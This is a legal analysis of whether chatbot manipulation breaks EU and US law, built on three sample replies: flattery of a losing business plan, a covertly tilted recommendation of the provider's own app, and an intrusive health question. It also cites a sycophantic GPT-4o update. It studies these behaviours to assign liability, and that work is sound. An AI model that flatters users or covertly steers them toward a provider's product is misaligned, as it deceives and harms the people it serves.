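*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a computer science paper, describes manipulation along four dimensions: whether training rewards the influence, whether the system acts with intent, whether people are unaware of the influence, and whether it harms them. A system has intent in this sense if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which does not require consciousness or a human kind of mind. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses the same definition to separate a systematic pattern of manipulation from something that happened by chance.

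Carroll and colleagues suggest looking for this kind of intent by changing how people respond and seeing whether the system adapts to keep its influence over them. For Reply A, a tester could present the same weak plan as coming from a user who longs for encouragement and then from one who enjoys harsh criticism. A model that praises the plan both times may just tend to praise. If it praises the plan for one user and harshly criticizes it for the other, and does the same with a strong plan, it is adjusting its verdict to please each user.

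The researchers acknowledge problems with both options. There is no agreed way to measure a system's intent, which makes it a poor basis for a rule. But a definition that leaves intent out can include accidents, such as a harmful move that a system makes once while trying things at random. They leave the choice open, though not all later researchers have. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from the user. That definition fits the control version of Reply B well, since the order to recommend the app is hidden in the system prompt, but the original may have no objective behind it.

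The first premise is therefore doubtful, though a court could reasonably accept it. Legislators can settle the matter by defining manipulation. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts that a precise definition can capture the ordinary concept. He proposes that the law use an approximate definition that picks out the kinds of manipulation worth regulating.

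### Whether a model can have the intention

Most lawyers accept that the model has no intention of its own in the legal sense. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, write that today's AI agents do not have intentions in the way that humans do, but they don't conclude that the law should ignore what these agents do. Partnerships and corporations have no single human mind either, and courts often decide what they intended by applying rules rather than by looking for a mental state.

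Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, challenge the premise more directly. They cite experiments in which autonomous AI agents persisted in their goals and formed strategies, and propose a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat AI conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule. They argue that courts can do this without granting AI systems legal status. The case for treating conduct as intentional would be weak for a one-off reply such as Reply C, which involves no long-term goal or strategy. It would be stronger for a chatbot that returned to the subject of the user's health over several days, trying a new approach each time.

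Some writers would make the AI system itself a legal person that can bear responsibility. Shruti Rajagopalan argues against this in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but always with human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. A chatbot with legal personality but no such officeholder would have nobody to answer for it, and it could not pay a fine unless someone gave it money.

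### The company that keeps a profitable flaw

Even if no human intended the manipulation when the chatbot was released, someone may intend it a few months later. Suppose nobody at the provider knows about the tilt in Reply B when the chatbot launches in January. In March an analyst finds that the chatbot recommends the company's bookkeeping app over better ones in most conversations, and that this has increased sales. In April a manager reads the analysis and decides to leave the model unchanged.

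From April onwards the company at least knows what its chatbot does. American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, treats that knowledge as intent. Ayres and Balkin quote the rule from the *Restatement*, an influential summary of the law. If people know that a result is certain or substantially certain and go ahead anyway, the law treats them as if they had wanted it. The manager is in much the same position as the ticket reseller that kept its hidden fees after seeing them raise spending.

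The manager may even have a purpose in the strict sense. Suppose an engineer offers to remove the tilt overnight at no cost. A manager who accepts was only tolerating the tilt, but one who refuses because sales would fall wants the chatbot to favour the company's app and has adopted the flaw as a sales method. The chatbot's replies to users are the same in both cases.

The argument from missing intent therefore protects a company only until it finds the flaw and has had a reasonable time to repair it. Making liability depend on knowledge also favors companies that don't test their chatbots, because careful testing makes a company more likely to discover the flaws it would be liable for. Criminal courts limit this advantage by treating deliberate ignorance like knowledge, but that doesn't cover a company that never thought of testing. A standard of reasonable care does, because failing to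 test can itself be careless.

According to Carroll and colleagues, most American laws on deceptive trade practices do not require intent, but courts still regard proof of it as a key piece of evidence. An email in which the manager turns down the free repair could therefore help a regulator whether or not the law requires intent.

### Whose act a reply is

A company might admit carelessness and still argue that the reply was not its act, because the model generated the words, the user's question prompted them, and the conversation may have taken place on another company's website.

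Ayres and Balkin answer that a chatbot is a technology which some people use and which affects other people, so the law should find the responsible people behind it. They describe three ways to do so:

- A principal, meaning someone who acts through an agent, answers for what the agent does on their behalf, as an employer answers for its staff.
- People can be liable for carelessly designing, training or supervising an AI program.
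- People who host a program for others to use have to make it reasonably safe if they could foresee that it would cause harm.

The standard is objective in each case, so a court compares what happened with what a reasonable person would have done and does not need to find out what anyone was thinking. Where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the people who design, maintain and use the program acted reasonably. Where the law sets a stricter standard for humans, such as a financial adviser's duty to put the client first, they would apply that standard to AI too. A company should not be able to lower its duties by replacing an employee with a chatbot.

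Comparing a chatbot to an employee can lead to a different result than comparing it to a badly designed product. Suppose the provider tested its model thoroughly and the model still praised the hopeless plan in Reply A. If the chatbot is like an employee, the provider may be liable because a reasonable adviser would have noticed that the planned product cost more to make than customers would pay. If it is like a product, the provider can argue that its design and testing were reasonable and that no realistic alternative would have prevented every such mistake. Ayres and Balkin use both comparisons, but they choose the defective product when discussing false statements by chatbots. That choice favors careful developers and makes claims harder for users, who would have to prove what was wrong with the training.

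Several companies can also share responsibility. One may train the underlying model, another may fine-tune it and a third may offer it to customers. Ayres and Balkin would make each company's duty depend on its role. If the tendency to ask about illnesses in Reply C came from the original training, the company that trained the model had the best chance to remove it. But a recruitment site that deployed the chatbot could still have tested it on a few cover letters.

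The best-known decision about a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to a page that contradicted it, as the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, applied within a week and didn't get the refund. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

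Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that Air Canada was as responsible for what it said as for the text of a static page. He also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

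Rivers did not ask whether anyone at Air Canada intended the wrong answer. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless statement that is untrue or misleading, and the decision contains no evidence about how the airline built or tested the chatbot. In practice, a wrong answer without a good explanation was enough to make the airline liable. Although the legal test was carelessness, the result is close to liability for any inaccurate answer.

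The decision carries limited weight elsewhere. Within days, the legal academic Steve Hedley described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though probably the first of many such cases (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024). Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) presents it as a small step beyond earlier cases on pre-programmed automated tools. The step may be even smaller. Air Canada didn't explain what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been giving answers that someone had written in advance.

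The wrong answer in *Moffatt* was also a statement of fact about the airline's own rules. The tribunal's reasoning on attribution would apply to all three replies, since each comes from a chatbot that a company offers to the public. Its reasoning on misrepresentation would apply less well to Replies A and C, because the praise in Reply A is mostly opinion and Reply C is a question, which can be intrusive without being false.

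### The fairness of liability without fault

If a company is liable for every manipulative reply, however careful it was, it will sometimes pay for replies it could not have prevented. Many people find that unfair. Such a rule may also have bad side effects, because a company that can't avoid liability by being careful may stop its chatbot from discussing business plans at all.

Ayres and Balkin respond that the best reasons for the law to consider a person's state of mind are to protect human liberty and to avoid deterring lawful behaviour. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required proof of what the defendant understood, partly because people who fear prosecution may censor themselves. A chatbot has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. This answers only part of the objection, since the people who run the company can still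 fear lawsuits. A developer that expects to pay damages for every overgenerous compliment could train its chatbot to discourage good plans along with bad ones, and users would lose useful encouragement.

That danger is a reason to require reasonable care rather than perfection. For copyright, Ayres and Balkin propose something like a safe harbour, which would give a company a defence if it takes sufficient steps to reduce copying, even if some still occurs. A similar rule for flattery could protect developers that test for it before release, monitor complaints and fix the problems they find. Users would then bear the losses that still occur. The user who followed Reply A and lost €8,000 may have been no more at fault than the developer, so a rule that protects careful companies is not necessarily fairer.

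How much fault the law should require also depends on the legal consequence. A fine punishes a company for what it did, so it is reasonable to ask whether the company could have acted differently. An order to stop concerns future conduct and need not imply that anyone behaved badly. A factory owner who has unknowingly polluted a river may not deserve punishment but has no right to continue. Once a company receives such an order, it knows about the problem and can no longer plead ignorance if it does nothing.

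Such an order can still be expensive, because the company may have to retrain its model and may face heavy penalties for not complying. It is also harder to write for a chatbot than for a web page. A company can make its cancel button visible in an afternoon, and anyone can check that it has. No developer can promise that a model will never again praise a bad business plan, so an order about Reply A would have to set a limit on, for example, how often the chatbot may endorse plainly unprofitable plans in an agreed test.

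## Whether a reply is part of an online interface under DSA Article 25

Article 25 of the DSA is the EU provision written specifically against dark patterns, and a company whose chatbot flatters people is unlikely to escape it by arguing that nobody intended the flattery. The company would do better to argue that it doesn't run an online platform, or that another law already covers the reply. It could also argue that a sentence in a conversation isn't part of an interface, which no EU court has settled.

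### The wording of the ban

The ban in Article 25, reproduced in Prighter's *Online interface design and organisation* (2025), says that providers of online platforms may not "design, organise or operate" their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that "otherwise materially distorts or impairs" users' ability to make free and informed decisions.

The duty falls on whoever provides the platform, not on the businesses that sell or advertise there. Article 19 exempts most small providers, those with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The ban protects "recipients" of the service, who can be businesses as well as consumers. This is important for Reply A, the praise for a bad business plan, and Reply B, the recommendation of the provider's own bookkeeping app.

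Of the three verbs, "operate" is the most useful against a chatbot. In the control version of Reply B, somebody wrote "Always recommend our own app" into the system prompt, so a regulator can say that the company designed the steering. In the original version, nobody designed the steering, but the company still operates the software that does it. A 2025 Commission report on how the DSA fits together with other EU laws suggested that the three verbs are broad enough to cover what it called dynamic dark patterns.

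The DSA defines neither deception nor manipulation. Jakubek thinks that any forbidden influence has to be material, though the word "otherwise" suggests that the law presumes deception and manipulation to be material. Other scholars would apply no materiality threshold to either. On both views, a regulator has an easier case if it can show manipulation in Reply A. If it can show only a distortion, it must also prove that the distortion was large enough, and nobody has established how large that is.

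Recital 67 clearly supports judging manipulation by its effect, although a company could still argue that the word "manipulates" implies an intention. The recital describes dark patterns as distorting people's choices "either on purpose or in effect". It cannot add a duty that the article lacks, but it can settle what an ambiguous word means. The argument would also help the company little because the rest of the article's sentence covers other kinds of distortion. Jakubek also concludes that the ban requires no intent.

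Other parts of the recital are less helpful to a regulator. Its examples, in the text published by the Council of the EU, include "exploitative design choices" that direct people to actions that benefit the provider but may not be in their own interests. Reply B fits that description much better than Reply A, since the provider gains nothing from the lost €8,000. The list of examples is open, so the poor fit doesn't rule out Reply A. The recital adds that the ban should not stop providers from interacting directly with users and offering them additional services. The provider in Reply B would quote that passage. A regulator could answer that the user had asked for a comparison of bookkeeping apps and got a sales pitch that looked like one.

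### Generated words as interface or as content

The DSA defines an online interface as "any software, including a website or a part thereof", together with applications. A language model is software. Jakubek reads the definition as covering the software beneath the screen as well as what the screen displays, and on that reading the model's training and system prompt are part of the interface's design. A practical argument for also including the replies is that otherwise Article 25 would protect people from a misleading button beside the text box but not from anything the chatbot writes.

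The best argument that a reply is not part of the interface comes from the DSA's other definitions. A recommender system suggests information to users "in its online interface", and an advertisement is information that a platform presents "on its online interface". In both definitions, the interface is where information appears, and the information is separate from it. By the same logic, the praise in Reply A is content that appears in a chat window.

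That argument works best for information that comes from other people. An advertiser wrote the advertisement and a user wrote the post, so it makes sense to separate their words from the platform's design. But the provider's own software produced Reply A, and the user supplied only the question.

Critics of platforms treat the platform's own words as part of its design. Mohanlal, in *Investigation*, describes a study by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom of suspected breaches on six large platforms. Snapchat sent what the group calls "fake friend" notifications, which looked like messages from a friend but were the platform's own announcements that the friend had posted something. Facebook and the fashion retailer Zalando used text in their cookie banners to play down privacy concerns. Shein, another fashion retailer, displayed messages that a product had almost sold out. None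 of these messages came from a language model, and the group's view does not bind a court. But in each case the problem was at least partly what the words led people to believe, and Article 25 makes no exception for words that a model wrote.

Article 25(3) lists three practices on which the Commission may issue guidelines: giving more prominence to certain choices when asking the user for a decision, asking again for a choice the user has already made, and making it harder to end a service than to sign up. A designer would normally do these things with colours, pop-ups and menus, but a chatbot can do all of them in conversation. It can describe one app in five enthusiastic sentences and its rivals in one. It can bring up the user's health again after the user has declined to discuss it. Where customers have to cancel through a chatbot, the conversation is the cancellation procedure, so it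 would be odd to treat it as separate from the interface.

If every generated sentence counted as part of the interface, Article 25 would become a general rule on accuracy. It would cover a chatbot that gives the wrong time for a train, since that error in effect deceives the user. Legislators who wrote about default settings and cancel buttons are unlikely to have meant to forbid such errors. A court could avoid this result by looking at what a model does regularly. If a model praises weak business plans in most conversations, the praise is a regular feature of how the software operates, much like a default setting. A single mistaken sentence is easier to treat as content.

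On this approach, Reply C, the question about illnesses during work on a cover letter, looks most like an interface element. The user has to decide whether to disclose something, as with an unnecessary field in a form. Reply B arranges a choice between products, but it fits the first example in Article 25(3) awkwardly because the user asked for the recommendation. Reply A is the hardest to treat as part of an interface, because it gives an opinion without offering options or requiring a decision. The case against it depends on showing that the model gives the same opinion far too often.

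These arguments rest on the text alone. When Jakubek's thesis appeared in 2026, the Commission had issued no guidelines on Article 25 and the EU's Court of Justice had not ruled on it. Jakubek also notes that some scholars doubt whether the ban covers steering that software tailors to each person, even though its broad wording seems to come close to describing such steering.

### Which chatbots are online platforms

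Even if a reply is part of an interface, Article 25 binds only online platforms, which store information provided by users and make it public at the users' request. "Public" means available to a potentially unlimited number of third parties. An ordinary standalone chatbot is not an online platform, because the model generates the reply and only one user sees it.

The European Commission put ChatGPT in the DSA's class of very large online search engines on 31 August 2026, as it announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. On the same day it classed the discussion site Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large online platforms. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, as Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users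 in the EU for ChatGPT's search function alone, far above the 45 million required. The additional duties that come with designation apply by January 2027.

Article 25, the DSA's ban on dark patterns, is one of the obligations that apply to all online platforms. A further set of obligations applies to very large platforms and very large search engines. Designation as a search engine brings only this further set, so ChatGPT is in the DSA's strictest tier but is not subject to the ban on dark patterns.

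The Commission distinguished the three services by what their users can do. Euronext reports that Reddit and Roblox enable users to disseminate content, whereas ChatGPT qualifies as a search engine. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026), Stan adds that the platform label would have shielded OpenAI from liability. The DSA protects hosting services that don't know about illegal material, but only for information they store at a user's request, so it probably wouldn't have protected OpenAI for sentences that its own model wrote.

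OpenAI could still become subject to Article 25 if part of ChatGPT worked as a platform. A public gallery where users publish their own chatbots might qualify, unless it were only a minor and ancillary feature. The ban would then most naturally apply to the gallery, for example to how it ranked the chatbots, and not to a private conversation about a business plan.

A chatbot inside a social network is in a different position. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* quotes a Commission source as saying that if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as the chatbot Grok is part of X, "then the conclusion would have been different". The Commission acted on this view in January 2026, when it opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service in the EU.

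X has a reasonable counter-argument under Article 2(2), which excludes services that aren't intermediary services from the DSA, even if a company provides them "through the use of an intermediary service". X could say that Grok is a separate text-writing service that customers reach through a social network. This argument is most plausible for a private conversation in Grok's own tab, and much less plausible when a user calls on Grok beneath somebody's post, because the answer then appears publicly in the thread as part of what the platform shows to everyone.

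| Chatbot | Status under the DSA | Does Article 25 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone chatbot without web search | Probably not an intermediary service | No |
| ChatGPT | Very large online search engine | No, unless part of it is also a platform |
| Grok on X | Feature of a very large online platform | Probably, especially to public replies |
| Meta AI in Facebook or Instagram | Feature of a very large online platform | Probably |
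| My AI in Snapchat | Feature of an app whose social network is a very large platform | Doubtful |

The doubt about My AI arises because people talk to it in the part of Snapchat where they also message their friends. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service. Meta offers Meta AI both within Facebook and as a standalone app, so the same model could give the same user the same flattering answer in both places but break Article 25 only in Facebook.

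### What the UCPD and the GDPR take away

Article 25(2) excludes practices "covered by" the UCPD or the GDPR from the ban. The Commission's proposal of December 2020 had no general ban on dark patterns. In January 2022, the European Parliament voted for one that would have bound all intermediary services, including search engines. In the final negotiations that spring, the legislators confined the ban to online platforms and excluded practices that existing consumer and data protection law already covered. These two limits now keep most chatbot replies out of Article 25.

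The legislators didn't explain what "covered" means, and there are two main readings. On the wide reading of the exclusion, the UCPD covers every commercial practice that a business directs at consumers, fair or unfair, so Article 25 applies to none of them. According to Jakubek, the Higher Regional Court in Bamberg, Germany, adopted this reading in February 2025. It sets a clear boundary, but it gives businesses a protection against dark patterns on online platforms that consumers lack, which is an odd result for a law whose stated aims include consumer protection.

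On the narrow reading, the UCPD covers only the practices it prohibits, and Article 25 fills the gaps. Jakubek prefers this reading because the UCPD describes its scope as unfair commercial practices rather than commercial practices in general. Recital 67 also supports it, since the recital applies the ban "to the extent that" other law does not already cover a practice. But the narrow reading also has an awkward consequence. A company facing a DSA fine of up to 6 per cent of its turnover could defend itself by proving that it had broken the UCPD, under which the fine might be smaller.

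The exclusion for the GDPR may be almost as important for chatbots. Jakubek cites guidelines adopted in September 2025 by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The guidelines state that the GDPR applies to designs that use personal data to tailor the choices people see. Jakubek says it also applies to designs that aim to make people disclose more data. Reply C is an example, if it counts as a design. A chatbot that adjusts its flattery to a stored profile of the user would also process personal data, so even Reply A could fall under the GDPR once the company switched on a memory feature.

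Suppose that a social network offers the chatbot and that a court accepts the replies as part of its interface. The two readings then leave the following for Article 25:

| | Wide exclusion | Narrow exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Reply A: praise for the plan | Users acting as businesses, and consumers if the praise is not a commercial practice | Also consumers if the UCPD does not prohibit the praise |
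| Reply B: the provider's own app | Business customers only | Also consumers if the UCPD does not prohibit the recommendation |
| Reply C: questions about health | Nothing, if the GDPR covers the question | The question, if the GDPR permits it |

Reply B shows how arbitrary the wide reading can be. A freelance designer who needs a bookkeeping app for work could rely on Article 25 because she is not a consumer, but someone who wants the same app to track household spending could not. Article 25 is more likely to apply to Reply A than to Reply B because the user spends the €8,000 on a business and buys nothing from the chatbot's provider, which makes the link to a commercial practice weaker. These results are the same in the control versions, where someone gives an order to produce the replies.

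A 2023 directive on financial services sold at a distance copies much of Article 25(1) into the Consumer Rights Directive but leaves out the exclusion. Jakubek suggests that legislators may have wanted to avoid the same uncertainty. The Commission's review of digital consumer law, which Jakubek also cites, records a widespread view that authorities would take considerable risks by bringing cases under Article 25.

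### The decision against X and other cases

The Commission took that risk on 5 December 2025, when it fined X €120 million in its first decision finding a breach of the DSA. Part of the case concerned the blue checkmark beside users' names. As Twitter, the company had given the mark to accounts whose owners it had verified, many of them public figures. It later sold the mark to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking who they were, and still called the accounts "verified".

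The Commission held that this deceived users about whether an account was authentic and exposed them to scams and impersonation. The DSA doesn't require a platform to verify anyone, but a platform that claims to have verified users must have done so. The Commission compared what people would take the checkmark to mean with what X had actually checked, and its reasoning doesn't depend on X wanting users to be fooled by impostors. A fine under Article 74 still requires intent or negligence, so the Commission must have thought X was at least negligent.

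The decision on X's checkmark helps a regulator with chatbots in one respect. The checkmark was deceptive entirely because of its false meaning, which makes it harder to argue that Article 25 concerns only the position and colour of buttons. But X chose to sell the checkmark, announced the change and showed everyone the same symbol, so the decision offers little guidance on an effect that nobody chose and that varies between users. The amount of the fine also doesn't show the penalty for deceptive design alone, because it covers X's failures over its advertising archive and researchers' access to data as well.

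The Commission did not discuss Article 25(2), although X sells the checkmark to consumers and a national authority might have dealt with it under the UCPD. Jakubek classes the decision as one about dealings between businesses. That seems too narrow, since the checkmark also misled ordinary readers and the Commission took all of X's users into account when it calculated the fine. A better explanation may be that someone deciding whether to trust an account is usually not buying anything. X challenged the decision before the EU's General Court in February 2026, which could give EU judges their first chance to interpret the ban. They can also cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

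Other cases have also concerned decisions that are not purchases. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram used dark patterns in their procedures for reporting illegal content. In the same month, an Amsterdam court ruled for Bits of Freedom against Meta over the choice of feed. Facebook switched people who had chosen a feed not based on profiling back to the profiled one when they reopened the app, and the court ordered Meta to respect their choice. An investigator could reproduce that fault in a minute. None of these cases involved a reply written by a language model.

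### The duties to assess and reduce systemic risks

Neither limit applies to Articles 34 and 35, which bind very large search engines as well as very large platforms and contain no exclusion for practices under the UCPD or the GDPR. Every year, a provider must assess the systemic risks that arise from the design or functioning of its service and related systems, including algorithms. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Intent is irrelevant to the assessment, because the way a service functions can create a risk that nobody at the company intended.

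The list of risks includes harm to people's physical and mental well-being and to fundamental rights, among them data protection and a high level of consumer protection. Reply B could therefore matter as a threat to consumers and Reply C as a threat to privacy. A lost investment fits the list less well, but the GPT-4o update that Reply A resembles also validated people's doubts and fuelled their anger, which could affect their well-being. In each case the risk has to be systemic, so one bad reply isn't enough, but a tendency that reaches tens of millions of people might be.

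The DSA's recitals describe duties that suit chatbots fairly well. Providers should test their algorithms, adapt them where necessary, and keep the supporting documents, including test data. Independent auditors check their work. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that researchers approved under Article 40 will also be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and assess its countermeasures. A regulator investigating sycophancy could learn more from such records than from screenshots.

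For ChatGPT, much depends on how far these duties extend beyond web search. Stan writes that the designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine find no such separation in the Commission's decision. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" under Article 34, and that the assessment should in any case look at how the underlying model selects and presents information. If Stan is right and a court rejects the "related system" argument, OpenAI might have to assess Reply B when ChatGPT searches the web for bookkeeping apps but not when it recommends one without searching, a difference users would hardly notice.

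The Commission has used these articles successfully against a design that encouraged compulsive use. TikTok Lite gave people points for tasks such as watching videos. After the Commission opened proceedings in 2024, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU and not replace it with a similar one. The Commission did not have to prove that anybody had been deceived, or that TikTok intended to make anyone dependent on the app.

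Removing a rewards programme is simpler than reducing flattery, however, and Article 35 doesn't specify how much flattery is too much. OpenAI could respond to the risk with better tests, a changed reward signal or a warning to users, and the Commission would have to show that the response was inadequate. The duties also don't cover the many chatbots that are neither part of a very large platform nor a search engine with 45 million monthly users in the EU. A bank's or retailer's own chatbot usually falls outside both Article 25 and Article 34, so its customers have to rely on other laws.

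## Whether a reply is an unfair commercial practice

Customers of a bank or shop whose chatbot falls outside the DSA can still rely on the UCPD, which remains in force while legislators consider the proposed Digital Fairness Act. It applies to businesses of every size, whether or not a sentence in a conversation counts as part of an interface. A court first asks whether a trader engaged in a commercial practice directly connected with a product. If so, the court checks the blacklist of practices that are always unfair, then asks whether the practice was misleading or aggressive. A practice that is not blacklisted, misleading or aggressive can still break the general clause, which concerns professional diligence and the effect on consumers' decisions.

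### One wrong answer to one customer

Under the European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), a trader is any person or company acting for business purposes, or anyone acting in a trader's name or on its behalf. That plainly includes a company that offers a chatbot to the public. A commercial practice is "any act, omission, course of conduct or representation" by a trader that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. This definition is broad enough to cover a chatbot's statements and questions. But the word "practice" suggests a habit, and a company could object that a single reply that nobody planned and no other user received isn't a practice.

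The Hungarian cable television company UPC made the same objection about a clerical error. In April 2010 a long-standing customer named Szabó wanted to cancel at the end of the period he had already paid for. The invoice didn't show the dates, so he asked UPC, which replied that the period ended on 10 February 2011. The correct date was 10 January. Szabó cancelled with effect from 10 February and then received a bill for 5,243 forints, roughly €20, for the extra weeks, during which he was also paying another provider.

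The consumer authority fined UPC 25,000 forints, less than €100. A Budapest court set the fine aside, reasoning that UPC had not intended to mislead anyone and that one error affecting one customer was not a practice. It added that Szabó could have found the right date elsewhere. Hungary's supreme court then asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the directive. In *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015), the Court of Justice disagreed with the Budapest court on every point.

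The judges explained that the directive sets no minimum number of incidents or victims, and that a consumer could hardly prove that a company had misinformed other people too. UPC's lack of intention was "entirely irrelevant". Article 11(2) lets courts and authorities stop an unfair practice "even without proof of actual loss or damage or of intention or negligence". It was enough that UPC had given objectively wrong information that could influence the customer's decision. Intention, the frequency of the practice and the harm it caused can still affect the penalty.

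The outcome was not obvious beforehand. Advocate General Wahl had advised the judges to rule otherwise, as the legal news site Lexgo reports in *ECJ further extends scope of unfair commercial practices directive*.

A trader can commit an unfair commercial practice even if it was careful. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency had advertised certain hotels as exclusively its own because the hotels had promised it exclusivity, but the hotels broke their promise. The Court of Justice held that if a practice meets the test for a misleading action, a national court need not also ask whether the trader lacked diligence, and it repeated this in UPC's case. Under this rule, it therefore makes no difference whether a company knew, or could have known, about a misleading reply.

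A chatbot's answer about the company's own terms closely resembles the answer UPC gave. If Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a consumer in the EU about refunds, as it did Jake Moffatt, a consumer authority could have acted without asking whether the airline had been careless. The Court's reasoning concerns what the customer received, so it should not matter whether a person or a program wrote the answer.

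The comparison works less well for the three replies. A date is either right or wrong, whereas the praise in Reply A is mostly opinion. UPC's answer was also about its own contract with Szabó, while the user in Reply A asked about a business plan unrelated to the chatbot's provider.

The number of wrong answers is a further difficulty. UPC could easily have avoided its mistake, but a large chatbot service gives wrong answers every day, and no developer knows how to prevent them all. If each one were an unfair practice, nobody could lawfully offer a general chatbot to consumers in the EU. The Court might answer that national authorities can keep the penalties small. A judge who finds that unsatisfactory will probably look for a limit on which replies count as commercial practices. The most promising basis for one is the requirement of a direct connection with a product.

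### Advice that sells nothing

The current version of the EU directive includes digital services and digital content in its definition of a product, so both the chatbot and the bookkeeping app in Reply B are products. Reply B recommends a product the provider sells, so the direct connection is clear. The user asked for the recommendation, but Szabó had also asked for the answer he received.

Reply A is a much harder case. A regulator could argue that a chatbot provider supplies its service by replying, so every reply is directly connected with supplying a product. *UPC Magyarorszag* gives this argument some support, because the Court held that the directive covers what a trader tells customers during a contract. But the definition treats the practice and the product as separate. UPC's answer about the invoice was information about its television service. If one of its channels had broadcast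 a bad investment tip, few lawyers would have called the tip a commercial practice by UPC. The praise in Reply A is more like the broadcast than the answer, since it is part of what the provider supplies. A user who receives poor service may have a claim under contract law, which the UCPD does not affect.

The Court of Justice considered a similar problem in *RLvS* (2013), where a free German newspaper had published articles that other companies sponsored. The Court held that the UCPD could not be used against the publisher in those circumstances, because the articles promoted other companies' products and were unlikely to affect anyone's decision to pick up the paper. A chatbot provider is in much the same position if its chatbot recommends running shoes from a manufacturer it has no dealings with. The provider's defence is stronger than the newspaper's, because nobody paid for the recommendation.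 If the provider earned a commission on the shoes, a regulator could argue that it was promoting them on the manufacturer's behalf.

Advice about life in general is even further from a sale, because someone who asks whether to move in with a partner isn't buying anything. Recital 7 of the directive also excludes practices whose main purpose isn't to influence purchases, such as companies' reports to investors.

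A regulator has one way round this problem for Reply A. A transactional decision includes a decision to keep a product, and flattery may persuade users to keep their subscriptions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* summarises experiments in which people were more willing to use a sycophantic model again. The regulator could argue that users would cancel if they knew how indiscriminate the praise was. This argument would protect the monthly fee but not the €8,000 that the user lost, and it would require evidence about why users keep subscribing.

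The user in Reply A may not be a consumer, because a court could decide that someone setting up a business is already acting for business purposes. The argument about subscriptions fits better if the same person pays for the chatbot mainly for private use.

### The shop that uses someone else's model

A reply is much more closely connected with a sale when a shop offers the chatbot. Suppose a customer with bad knees asks a sports shop's chatbot whether a €2,000 treadmill is a good purchase. The chatbot calls it a wonderful idea and says the treadmill is ideal for bad knees, which is untrue. This is the same kind of sycophancy as in Reply A, but it concerns a product's fitness for purpose, one of the topics on which the directive expressly forbids misleading information. If the customer buys the treadmill, the money also goes to the company whose chatbot gave the advice.

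| Type of reply | From a general chatbot's provider | From a shop's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for a bad idea | Connected with a product mainly if it keeps people subscribed | Connected when the idea involves buying from the shop |
| A tilted recommendation | Connected if the provider sells the product or someone pays for the recommendation | Connected, because the shop sells what it recommends |
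| A needless health question | Usually only a weak connection | Connected if the shop uses the answer to sell something |

The shop is the deployer and the trader that customers deal with. It is responsible for a misleading reply even if another company trained the model, because the UCPD applies regardless of who wrote the statement. The model's provider may fall outside the directive, because it sells access to the shop and the directive leaves dealings between businesses to national law. A regulator could claim that the provider acts on the shop's behalf when its servers send replies to the shop's customers, but that would stretch the definition of a trader.

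So the provider may not be liable even though it could retrain the model, and the shop that is liable may know almost nothing about the training. This is less unfair than it sounds, because the shop chose the model and can change the system prompt, restrict the chatbot to certain questions, or switch it off. It can also try to recover its costs from the provider if their contract allows.

### The blacklist and misleading replies

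None of the three replies fits the blacklist well. Deceptive Design's *Legislation in the European Union* lists the entries most relevant to dark patterns, including false urgency, fake invoices and covert advertising. Covert advertising is the closest match for Reply B, but that entry covers paid editorial content, and Reply B involves no advertising deal. The directive still requires intent in at least one entry, since the ban on bait and switch (advertising one product and then refusing to sell it) expressly requires an intention to promote a different product.

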